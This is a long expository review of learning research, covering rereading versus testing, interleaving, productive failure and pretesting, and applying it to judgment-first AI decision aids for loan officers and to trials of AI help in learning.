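The students who only read the passage were the most confident but remembered the least after a week. They had read it about 14 times, compared with 3.4 times for the students who took three tests. Their confidence made some sense when they reported it, because they remembered the most at that point. They seem to have assumed that this advantage would last.

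The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because each test lasted ten minutes and each reading period only five. Students who took three tests therefore spent 35 minutes on the passage, compared with 20 minutes for those who only read. But Roediger and Karpicke had already run an experiment with 120 students in which both activities took seven minutes. Rereading was slightly better after five minutes (81% versus 75%), but taking a test was clearly better after two days (68% versus 54%) and after a week (56% versus 42%).

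The ratings favoured different methods. Students who only read were more confident than those who were tested, but they also found the passage less interesting, perhaps because they were bored by the fourteenth reading. Roediger and Karpicke did not ask which method students preferred, and each student in this experiment used only one, so the results show misplaced confidence more clearly than misplaced preference.

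### Mixing examples or grouping them

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, let 120 students compare two study methods. The students saw six landscapes by each of 12 artists, with each painting shown for three seconds. For half of the artists, all six paintings appeared in a row. The other artists' paintings were mixed together. The students then tried to identify who had painted some new landscapes.

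Kornell and Bjork found that students identified artists better after studying their paintings in mixed order than in groups by artist. They had expected grouping to work better, since seeing an artist's paintings together should make it easier to notice what they have in common. In the first round of the test, students identified 61% of the artists they had studied in mixed order and 35% of those they had studied in groups. Over the whole test, 78% of students did better with mixing. Yet when Kornell and Bjork asked which method had helped more, 78% said grouping had been at least as good.

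The usual explanation for the benefit is that mixing makes it easier to compare artists, and the test required telling them apart. Grouping may have made each style feel familiar without showing how the artists differed.

This result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people mistake what they can recall now for what they will remember later. The test began 15 seconds after the last painting disappeared, following a short counting task. Mixing was already better by then, so students had misjudged what they had learned, not just what they would forget.

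In some motor tasks, grouped practice does look better at first. Bjork and Bjork describe a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, who had people learn three sequences for knocking down small barriers. People who practised one sequence at a time improved faster than people who practised all three in random order. But when tested in random order ten days later, the first group seemed to have learned almost nothing. In a similar experiment on keystroke patterns by Simon and Bjork (2001), people who had practised the patterns in mixed order predicted their scores for the next day quite accurately, while those who had practised one pattern at a time were far too confident.

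### Why people keep preferring grouped study

Yan, Bjork and Bjork (2016), in *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions*, used the same painting task to find out why people favour grouping and what would change their minds. In one experiment, 109 students rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to recognise a new work by each artist. After three paintings by an artist, the average rating was 62 for grouped artists and 52 for mixed ones. After six, the gap was smaller, with averages of 71 and 68. This fits the idea that grouping feels easier, especially early on.

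But the feeling of ease can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, after studying, people saw a new painting by each artist, labelled with the artist's name. Their ratings now favoured the mixed artists (69 versus 60), so they had some sense of having learned those styles better. Across the two experiments, 72% still said grouping had been more effective. Yan and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by McCabe, who only described the painting experiment to students and asked which method would work better. Fewer than 7% chose mixing. These students had not looked at any paintings, so they must have relied on existing beliefs, perhaps from years of textbooks that cover one topic at a time.

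Such beliefs also affected how people explained their results. Yan and colleagues told 75 people how many paintings they had identified with each method. Of the 20 who had done better with grouping, 12 gave the method as the main reason. Of the 45 who had done better with mixing, only 16 did, while 20 decided that the artists they had studied that way must have been easier. A loan officer who caught more of an AI's mistakes after answering first could similarly attribute the improvement to easier files.

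Yan and colleagues then tried to persuade people directly. In three experiments, they told some people that 90% of learners do better with mixing, and gave others additional reasons to believe it. In a fourth, people studied and took a test with one method before starting the other, which made it much clearer which method had produced which result.

| What people experienced or heard before judging | Said mixing worked better |
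| --- | --- |
| Both methods in one session, no explanation | 12% |
| Also heard that 90% of people learn better with mixing | 40% |
| Also heard that focusing on one artist might feel easier | 35% |
| Also heard why mixing works | 44% |
| Methods in separate rounds, no explanation | 46% |
| Methods in separate rounds, full explanation | 75% |

The full explanation worked best on people who had tried mixing before grouping. Afterward, 93% of them judged mixing better, compared with 56% of those who had tried grouping first.

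Yan and colleagues emphasise how eager people were to place themselves in the exceptional 10%. But the 90% figure overstated how many people did better with mixing in these experiments. Counts published for the first three persuasion experiments imply that only about 45% of people scored higher with mixing, while 35% scored higher with grouping and the rest tied. Many people who thought they were exceptions could therefore have had scores that supported their belief.

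Those scores were weak evidence, because two of the three experiments tested people on only six paintings per method. People also don't seem to have relied on them. After the full explanation, 38% of those who had scored higher with mixing judged mixing better, compared with 50% of those who had scored higher with grouping. So neither the general finding nor their own results persuaded most people.

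*Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* describes corrections of this kind as often ineffective, with only small improvements when they work. ("JOLs" are judgments of learning, people's predictions of what they will remember.) But some mistaken beliefs are easier to change. Yan and colleagues cite deWinstanley and Bjork (2004), who found that people who had remembered more by generating information than by reading it applied the lesson to the next passage without any explanation. For designers, letting people try each method separately and see the results looks more promising than telling them which is better.

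### Smooth lectures and hard-to-read fonts

Rereading increases confidence and weakens later memory, but ease can also change confidence without changing how much people learn. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, showed students one of two short videos of the same science explanation. The lecturer stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently in one video, and slumped over her notes and spoke haltingly in the other. Students who watched the fluent video expected to remember much more than those who watched the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

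Later work found similar results. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) summarises earlier research as showing that a smooth delivery often raises students' predictions of their learning but has no effect on what they learn. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. These experiments used short videos, so they can't show that delivery is unimportant over a whole term, when students may skip a dull lecturer's classes or stop listening after an hour. Ratings of real courses need separate evidence.

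Beege, Mengelkamp and Nebel (2026), in *Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect*, trace interest in hard-to-read fonts to Diemand-Yauman and colleagues (2011), who found that university and high-school students learned more from text in such fonts. The proposed explanation was the same dual-process theory that underlies cognitive forcing. According to the theory, people switch from fast, intuitive thinking to slower analysis when reading feels difficult.

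The idea was attractive because changing a font costs nothing, but the benefit has mostly failed to replicate. A 2018 meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues found average effects of −0.01 standard deviations on recall and 0.03 on transfer, both essentially zero. Harder fonts did lower people's predictions of what they would remember, by 0.43 standard deviations. Other researchers have criticised the meta-analysis's methods, but the individual studies are also inconsistent. In a 2018 experiment by Geller and colleagues, people tended to remember cursive words better when the cursive was easy to read, which counts against the idea that harder-to-read text is more memorable.

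Hard-to-read fonts may still help people learn some kinds of material. Beege and colleagues taught biology to 76 people with text and to 74 with concept maps (diagrams of how ideas relate). They found no general effect of the font on learning in either experiment, although hard fonts made people feel more burdened by the presentation. Hard fonts improved learning, however, when the material was a set of fairly separate facts that people could take in one at a time. Beege and colleagues had predicted this from their earlier work, reasoning that such material leaves people enough mental capacity to cope with the font.

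That makes the finding more credible than a pattern spotted afterwards, but both experiments were small. An earlier suggestion that hard-to-read fonts help people with a large working memory failed to replicate. Beege and colleagues also found no sign that these fonts made people better at judging their own learning, another proposed benefit.

Hard-to-read fonts take more effort and lower people's confidence, as desirable difficulties do, but they usually don't improve learning. So people's dislike of a design is not evidence that it works.

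### Telling useful difficulty from useless difficulty

Bjork and Bjork have long stressed that many difficulties are undesirable. In their account, a difficulty helps only if it triggers mental processes that support learning and the learner knows enough to cope with it. In their 2020 article, they also discuss work by Hodges and Lohse, who suggest ways to identify useful difficulties in advance. Such a difficulty should be relevant to the task, require something the learner isn't already doing, and be possible for the learner to overcome.

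These ideas suggest that a difficulty is likely to be useful if overcoming it gives the learner practice at something the later task requires, and if the learner can usually succeed. Recalling a passage meets both conditions, because the final test required exactly that and Roediger and Karpicke's students could recall about 70% on their first attempt. Deciphering a bad font fails the first condition because the exam will not test it.

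Mathematics exercises test the rule well. When a worksheet has ten problems on the volume of a cone, students know which formula to use before they read the first one. They have to choose a formula if the worksheet mixes several shapes, as they will in an exam, so the rule predicts that mixing will help. In a 2007 experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, students who had practised volume problems in mixed order solved 63% of new ones a week later, compared with 20% for those who had practised one type at a time.

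A 1978 experiment by Kerr and Booth seems to go against the rule that practice works best when it matches the test. Children threw beanbags at a target on the floor that they couldn't see as they threw. Half of them always practised at one distance, while the others practised at shorter and longer distances. Everyone then took a test at the first group's distance, and the children who had never practised at that distance did better.

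Bjork and Bjork suggest that varied practice may have taught the children how to adjust their throws. The rule would fit this result if adjustment counted as the skill that the test required, but hardly anyone would have counted it that way before seeing the result. The rule is more useful for ruling out pointless difficulties than for choosing between two plausible ways to practise.

It also leaves out motivation, which Bjork and Bjork admit they used to neglect. Research on physical skills has found that people learn better when they feel they are succeeding, but desirable difficulties often make people feel they are learning less. Someone who gives up because practice feels hopeless won't get the delayed benefit.

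A loan officer who records a decision before seeing the AI's advice practices judging files, so the rule predicts that this will help the officer learn. A 30-second delay helps only if the officer uses it to think about the file. A beginner who can't yet judge files may gain little from either, although research on attempting an answer before being taught gives some reason to doubt this.

### Fluent answers from AI

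People also use ease to judge whether an answer is right, which is a problem when AI systems write clearly even when they are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

Longer answers don't seem to help people find errors reliably either. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge AI answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers left the reasoning intact but changed the conclusion to a wrong one, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how often people judged the answers correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

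| | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| AI right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People did much worse when the AI was wrong. With both short and long answers, they did worse than chance, which suggests that they tended to accept whatever the AI had written.

The apparent advantage of medium-length answers is much less certain. The seven wrong answers were split among three lengths, so each length had only two or three if they were spread evenly. Length also varied from question to question, so the errors in the medium answers may have been easier to spot. Friedman and colleagues did not report people's confidence, so their results can't show whether longer answers made people surer of wrong judgments.

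*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on what makes an answer convincing. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants paid attention to the details supporting an answer, contradictions among those details, and links to sources. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

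Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced acceptance of wrong ones. In the accuracy formula, explanations raised *c* and lowered *w*, while sources raised both.

Users' ratings did not reflect this difference. When answers came with either an explanation or sources, people were more confident in their own final answers, rated Theta's justification more highly and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A company that tested both features only by asking users would have learned that they liked both, but not that explanations alone increased overreliance. Sources are also a counterexample to any general rule that protective features get worse ratings, since people rated answers with sources more highly and copied fewer of the AI's errors.

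People also accepted fewer wrong answers when Theta's explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had arisen naturally in AI answers instead of adding them at random, so the answers with contradictions may have differed in other ways. But the finding suggests that people check an explanation to some extent, and that a smooth, consistent one gives them less reason to look further.

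Ratings may also partly explain why AI systems explain so much. Developers often train language models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to favour longer and more detailed ones. Kim and colleagues think this preference probably explains why language models rarely give an answer without supporting details. If they are right, users' preferences have helped make both right and wrong AI answers more persuasive.

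## Attempting an answer before being taught

For decades, psychologists and teachers have tested something like judgment-first design by having people try a question before they learn the answer. Almost every attempt succeeds in some of these experiments and fails in others.

### Producing a word instead of reading it

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, asked whether people remember a word better when they produce it themselves. In some earlier experiments people had chosen their own words and may have picked ones that were easy to remember, so Slamecka and Graf gave each card one likely answer to have everyone study the same words. In their first experiment, 24 students worked through 100 cards. Some saw cards like "rapid–f", knew that the missing word was a synonym, and said "fast". Others saw "rapid–fast" and read both words aloud. Everyone then tried to pick out the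 words they had said from sets of three.

Students who had produced the words recognised more of them, and the benefit appeared in all five experiments. In the last one, which had five rounds of study and testing, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read. Bertsch and colleagues (2007) later pooled 86 studies of this "generation effect" and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations.

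For Slamecka and Graf's students, producing a word improved their memory of it and also made them more confident when they correctly recognised it. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who remembered least after a week had been the most confident. The two kinds of confidence aren't quite comparable, because Slamecka and Graf's students rated each answer during the test, when they could tell whether a word felt familiar, while Roediger and Karpicke's predicted how well they would remember a week later.

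The generation effect is only loosely related to the loan officer's problem. Slamecka and Graf's students got about 94% of the words right, and the experimenters left the mistakes out of the results. An officer's first answer is wrong much more often. The students also already knew the word "fast" and only had to remember that it had come up.

### Wrong guesses before reading

Wrong answers can help too. In the first of five experiments in *The Pretesting Effect*, Richland, Kornell and Kao had 63 students read a two-page text about colour-blindness caused by brain damage. Some students first spent two minutes trying to answer five questions about the text. They got 5% right, then read for eight minutes. The other students read for the full ten minutes. Everyone then took a test.

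The questions might have helped only by showing students what to look for, so in the later experiments Richland and colleagues marked the important words or sentences for both groups. The table shows how many of the tested or marked questions students got right at the end, excluding any they had answered correctly before reading.

| Text and test | Questions first | Longer reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
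| Plain text | 75% | 56% |
| Key sentences in italics | 71% | 54% |
| Key words in bold | 82% | 64% |
| Key words in bold, test a week later | 55% | 45% |
| Key phrases in italics | 90% | 63% |

In the last experiment, a third group memorised the questions without trying to answer them, and scored 78%. So seeing the questions accounted for about 15 points of the benefit, and trying to answer them added another 12.

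Guessing an answer before studying it can improve recall more than spending the same time on study. *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning* (2009) reports experiments in which people guessed the second word of a pair, and it excludes the rare correct guesses. According to Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong*, recall was about 10% better after eight seconds of guessing followed by five seconds of study than after 13 seconds of study, both immediately and after an average of 38 hours.

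In Richland and colleagues' experiments, the benefit did not reliably extend to questions that students hadn't tried beforehand. All five experiments used the same text and asked about facts stated in it. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, found that trying conceptual questions before reading did not improve students' grasp of the concepts. In the experiments in *Testing unsuccessfully*, guessing helped people remember pairs of weakly related words but worsened their memory for unrelated pairs. A guess seems to need some connection to the right answer to help, and an officer who has read an applicant's file can usually make that kind of guess.

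Richland and colleagues did not ask students what they thought of being tested first. The researchers suspect that low scores put off both students and teachers, but their experiments provide no evidence about this.

### Failing at a problem before the lesson

Productive failure is a teaching method in which students attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it. Manu Kapur, who developed the method, describes it in *Learning from Productive Failure* (2015). Students first invent as many solutions as they can, without help. The teacher then compares their solutions with one another and with the standard solution, and teaches the standard one. Kapur expects the students' attempts to fail, but the attempts are supposed to show them what a good solution has to do, so that the lesson makes more sense.

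In his best-known experiment, 133 students aged 14 and 15 at a school in Singapore learned about standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. They got the number of goals three footballers had each scored in each of 20 seasons, and had to find a formula showing who was the most consistent.

Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, print the full data. All three players average 14 goals, with a best season of 19 and a worst of 9, so these figures can't show who is most consistent. Suppose a group of students adds up the changes from each season to the next, counting rises as positive and falls as negative. For one player, Mike Arwen, the total is zero even though his score changed by four or five goals every season, because the rises cancelled the falls. This method would make him look perfectly consistent.

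The standard deviation avoids this problem by squaring each season's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. It comes to 2.4 goals for Dave Backhand, 2.6 for Arwen and 3.4 for Ivan Right, so Backhand is the most consistent. Students who have already added up the distances and got zero can see why the formula squares them.

Both groups had the same teacher and four 50-minute periods:

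| Period | Problem first | Lesson first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Students work on the football problem in threes, without help | Teacher explains the formula with worked examples, and students solve similar problems |
| 2 | Students continue with the football problem | Students solve three more problems, and the teacher discusses them |
| 3 | Teacher compares students' solutions, then teaches the formula | Students solve the football problem in threes, and the teacher discusses it |
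| 4 | Students solve three practice problems, and the teacher discusses them | The same |

The groups that started with the problem came up with six solutions on average, but none found the standard formula. On a test the next day, these students were as good as the others at calculating a standard deviation. They were better at explaining why the formula works and at adapting it to a related problem they hadn't been taught.

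Students who produced more solutions also learned more. Kapur takes this as evidence that the attempts prepared them for the lesson. But students who were more interested might have produced more solutions and also learned more from any lesson.

Besides the order of events, the groups differed in how they spent their time. One spent two periods struggling with the football problem, while the other spent more time on routine exercises. Kapur also assigned whole classes to each method, so the classes may have differed from the start. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* reports the same pattern in two experiments with randomly assigned students. Those who tried the problem first were as skilled with procedures as the others, but showed better understanding and transfer.

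### What students thought of the struggle

Few of these studies measured how students felt, and none of their ratings isolates the effect of starting with a problem instead of a lesson. In another experiment, Kapur compared students who made their own failed attempts with students who evaluated other people's. Students who made their own attempts reported more mental effort, but there was no measurable difference in engagement, and they were more interested in seeing the right solution. They also understood the concept better afterwards.

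Trying a problem first may also help people judge more accurately what they know. DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2012), quoted in online notes titled *Productive failure*, found that children who explored mathematics problems before a lesson judged their competence more accurately than children who had the lesson first. Easy study often makes people's judgments of what they know less accurate.

Students don't always accept the extra work when they have a choice. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news release from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, describes a course that offered optional problems to attempt before the lectures. About 60% of students did them, so about 40% turned down work that their teachers thought would help them. Historically, 55% of students had passed the course, and the release reports a success rate "20 percent higher" for those who did the problems.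 This is weak evidence that the problems helped, because students who volunteer for extra work are probably more likely to pass anyway.

Kapur and Roll advise teachers to tell students repeatedly that struggle and some frustration are normal, and even a sign of learning. If this works, it may also change how students rate the method. An AI tool that only hides its advice behind an empty box doesn't prepare users in this way.

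### The case for teaching first

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) argued that teachers should not leave beginners to work things out. Kapur (2012) quotes them in *Productive failure in learning the concept of variance* as saying that "learners should be explicitly shown what to do and how to do it".

Critics of teaching by discovery draw on cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner looking for a solution has to keep track of the goal, the facts and the steps tried so far, which leaves little capacity for learning the underlying method. An expert has already combined many of these details into familiar patterns. The critics add that beginners may memorise their own mistakes, get too little practice with the correct method, or become frustrated and give up.

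The theory predicts that starting with a problem will work worst when the material is complex, meaning students have to consider many connected parts at once. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) tested this with primary-school pupils learning about the energy efficiency of lights. Pupils who had the lesson first did better on problems like those in the lesson. When the researchers made the material more complex, pupils who had the lesson first also did better on new kinds of problem.

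Sinha and Kapur (2021) pooled 166 comparisons between students who tried a problem before the lesson and students who had the lesson first. Kapur and Roll put the total at more than 12,000 participants. Trying the problem first improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), enough to move an average student above about 64% of those who had the lesson first. It made almost no difference to how well students carried out procedures (−0.03).

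Unlike the overall average, the estimate for pupils in roughly the second to fifth years of school slightly favoured teaching first (−0.09). Teaching first also did better for general skills such as designing a fair experiment. About three-quarters of the comparisons involved mathematics or physics, and Kapur and Roll acknowledge that evidence from other fields is scarce.

Ashman and colleagues' results fit this pattern in one respect, because their pupils were young. Age and complexity are hard to separate, since a ten-year-old has less relevant knowledge than an undergraduate and more of the same problem is therefore new to the child.

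Supporters of productive failure reply that students don't need to be good at the subject, as long as they have some intuitions to work with. Kapur and Bielaczyc tested the method in three Singapore schools with different levels of mathematical ability in *Designing for Productive Failure* (2012). Students at all three learned more when they started with the problem, and the weaker students produced nearly as many solutions as the stronger ones. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), prior knowledge made no difference to the later scores of students who had attempted a problem themselves, though it helped those who had watched the whole process instead.

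Two experiments on guidance also fit poorly with cognitive load theory, which implies that help during the attempt should make it more useful. In a study of 109 students, Kapur found that a class given hints and prompts while working on the problem learned less than a class that worked without them. Loibl and Rummel (2013) found that similar guidance led to better solutions but not better learning. But Kapur's study had only one class per method, so an unusually good class could explain his result.

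The supporters' other main reply is that many unsuccessful studies didn't use productive failure properly. Sinha and Kapur scored each study on seven features, such as whether students worked in groups and whether the lesson built on their solutions. Studies with more of these features found larger benefits, up to 0.58 standard deviations. Teachers can't easily include all seven. Kapur told Education Week (2024) that teachers in Singapore took about two to three years to learn the method.

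This reply may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Studies that assigned students at random had 32% of the features on average, compared with 77% for studies that did not. In the non-randomized studies, the classes often differed in other ways, such as having different teachers or extra prompts. Some of the apparent benefit of a faithful design could therefore come from these differences. Sinha and Kapur did not find a significant difference in results between the two kinds of study, so the problem may be small.

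They also estimate a benefit of 0.87 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, which is strange because such corrections usually lower an estimate. Their method uses only statistically significant results. When the true effect varies between studies, those results come mostly from the studies with larger effects, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, and mostly about what should happen in the first hour. Productive failure includes a full lesson, and Kapur and Roll stress that the attempt works only when a lesson follows. They recommend the method for three to five important ideas in a semester, and not for routine procedures.

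### From the classroom to AI advice

The most important difference between a lesson and AI advice is that the teacher is right. A student who disagrees with the teacher about the formula for standard deviation should always defer. But in the earlier example, the loan officer and the AI disagreed on 38 of 100 files, and the AI was wrong on 14 of them. An officer who treated every disagreement as a lesson would learn the wrong thing more than a third of the time.

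Answering first could even make this worse. In the pretesting experiments, a wrong guess helped people remember the correct answer that followed. If the same process works for any plausible answer, an officer who has just guessed may remember the AI's mistake especially well. None of the experiments here tested that, because they all gave people correct information after the guess.

A loan officer may wait months to learn whether a borrower repaid, or may never find out. Richland and colleagues warn that a failed test is probably of little use without feedback. They cite a study in which students answered old university-entrance questions and got no feedback. Those who did well on the first test remembered more later, but weaker undergraduates gained nothing and high-school students did worse. A bank could avoid this problem by training officers on old loans, since it already knows whether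 those borrowers repaid.

The classroom experiments also measured how well students did on a test the next day, whereas a bank usually wants a decision aid to improve decisions on current applications. Every group got the football problem wrong, which did no harm in a classroom, but a loan officer's mistake affects a real applicant. Better test scores are therefore no reason to expect better decisions on today's files. The mixed accuracy results from judgment-first experiments with AI don't count against the classroom findings either, because those experiments mostly measured performance on the case at hand.

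Students also have less reason to defend their first attempt than people using a decision aid do. Kapur and Roll's rule for the classroom is that "every answer that can be explained is a good answer", and students produce several solutions, so they needn't be attached to any one. A judgment-first screen usually asks for a single decision and records it. The veterinary radiologists who worked this way switched to the AI's answer in only about 5% of disagreements. They may sometimes have had good reasons to refuse, but a student who rejected a teacher's corrections that often would learn very little.

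Cognitive load theory's warning applies mainly to beginners. An officer who has judged thousands of files can probably form a first opinion without much strain. A new recruit who doesn't yet know which figures matter may be more like Ashman and colleagues' pupils, and might do better to study some worked examples before judging files alone.

The main remaining prediction is that officers who answer first, and later find out how the loans turned out, should become better at judging files without the AI than officers who always see its advice immediately. Trials in which students attempt problems before using a language model test this idea more directly.

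Attempting an answer should also teach an officer more than a 30-second wait, since Richland and colleagues' students learned more from trying to answer questions than from memorising them. How far that learning would extend to other cases is less clear. Pretesting mostly helped with the same questions students had already tried, while productive failure also helped with related problems, after a carefully designed lesson. An officer who only clicks "approve" or "refuse" before seeing the AI's answer gets much less instruction than those students did.

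The research gives little reason to think people will necessarily dislike answering first. Answering first will probably feel like more work, as it did to Kapur's students. Those students were no less engaged and were more curious about the answer, though an officer with forty files to clear may be less curious than they were.

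## Trials of AI help in learning

A bank could test whether loan officers learn more by judging files before they see the AI's advice. It would train one group that way and show another group the advice immediately, then switch the AI off and test both. None of the trials in this section used loan officers, but several gave students or workers AI help, took it away and measured what they could do alone. In some trials people did worse than if they had never had the AI, and in others they did better.

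### Answers or hints in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without books or AI. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

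Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the solutions and a list of common mistakes. In this table, each figure in the two AI columns is the average for classes without AI plus the estimated effect.

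| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Hint-giving tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look very successful. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had no AI.

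Bastani and colleagues think the plain chatbot did harm mainly because students used it as a crutch. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so its wrong answers could also have taught students bad methods. The researchers found no clear sign that students did worse on exam questions when the chatbot often made errors of logic on the matching practice problem. Such errors were by far the most common kind. But on problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam loss was only 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The exam scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

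Unlike the plain chatbot, the hint-giving tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions. The trial shows that both features together avoided the loss, but not that withholding answers would have been enough. Sungu, one of the researchers, called the tutor "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" in an interview for Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (2026). A better tutor might have improved exam scores.

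### When the AI's answers are right

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) largely prevented wrong answers by giving OpenAI's GPT-5 the solution to every problem. Anyone who typed "answer?" could get an accurate one. In three online experiments, some people worked through a series of problems with this chatbot in a sidebar, while others had no AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

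People solved more problems while they had the AI. This table shows how they did on the last three problems.

| | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

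The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the other group, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap between the groups in solving problems shrank to six points but remained significant, while the gap in skipping them could easily have been due to chance.

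Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence, since wrong answers had no penalty. But people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI or needed a few minutes to get used to working alone. The last three problems came immediately after the AI was removed, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts even an hour.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't show that hints are harmless. The 37 who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, while the group that never had access solved 77%. Both had worked without AI help, so the 12-point difference probably reflects who chose not to use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*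 (2026) has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers had varied the cost of help at random, but this comparison is between people who made different choices.

### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning for work by having 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

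The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster (about 23 minutes compared with 25), but all 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. Some people with AI spent several minutes writing a single question to it.

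Quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably gave them practice at this. Checking AI-written code takes the same skill, so in this case using the AI may have made people worse at supervising it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the chatbot. The seven people who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the average of the group without AI. The four who had the chatbot write everything averaged 39%, though they finished fastest. These groups were tiny, and more capable programmers may have preferred to write their own code.

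### Unlocking the AI after a struggle

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested a design closer to judgment-first. They had 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answer three questions on each. One group could use a chatbot throughout, and another had no chatbot. For the third group, a program decided when to unlock the chatbot.

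The researchers trained this program by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. They trained it on simulated students, rewarding it when the students finished tasks and when it unlocked the AI after failed attempts, and penalising it for unlocking the AI too early. After the reading, the real students did an unrelated drawing activity, then answered new questions without AI and judged whether each of their answers was right.

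| | AI always available | AI timed by the program | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 8 | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Own answers judged correctly, out of 8 | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Requests to the AI per student | 11.25 | 2.46 | 0 |

Students with timed access to the AI did significantly better than those who always had it, and were better at judging their own answers. They did about as well as students with no AI.

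It's hard to attribute the benefit to the timing, though, because 43% of the timed group never used the AI. The program may have helped only by keeping students away from the chatbot, in which case giving them no access would have worked as well. The researchers suggest that timed access was better than no access, because students with timed access made fewer mistakes while working through the texts, but that difference disappeared after they adjusted for gender.

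The comparison with unrestricted access has weaknesses too. Everyone in a session was in the same group, and there were only nine sessions, so an unusually attentive or distracted roomful of students could have affected the averages. The experimenters also strongly encouraged students to use the AI whenever they had it, which may have led the unrestricted group to use it more than they would have at home.

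Some students learned to get around the restriction. One noticed that the AI appeared after wrong answers and was tempted to answer wrongly on purpose. Similarly, a loan officer might enter a careless first judgment just to see the AI's recommendation.

### Trials in which AI improved learning

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary chatbots helped. In the study, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and the others had the web and the college library. Everyone took a short test without AI immediately afterwards and a longer one about a week later.

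| | AI forbidden | AI allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test straight after studying | 56.3% | 63.0% |
| Test a week later | 49.5% | 54.6% |

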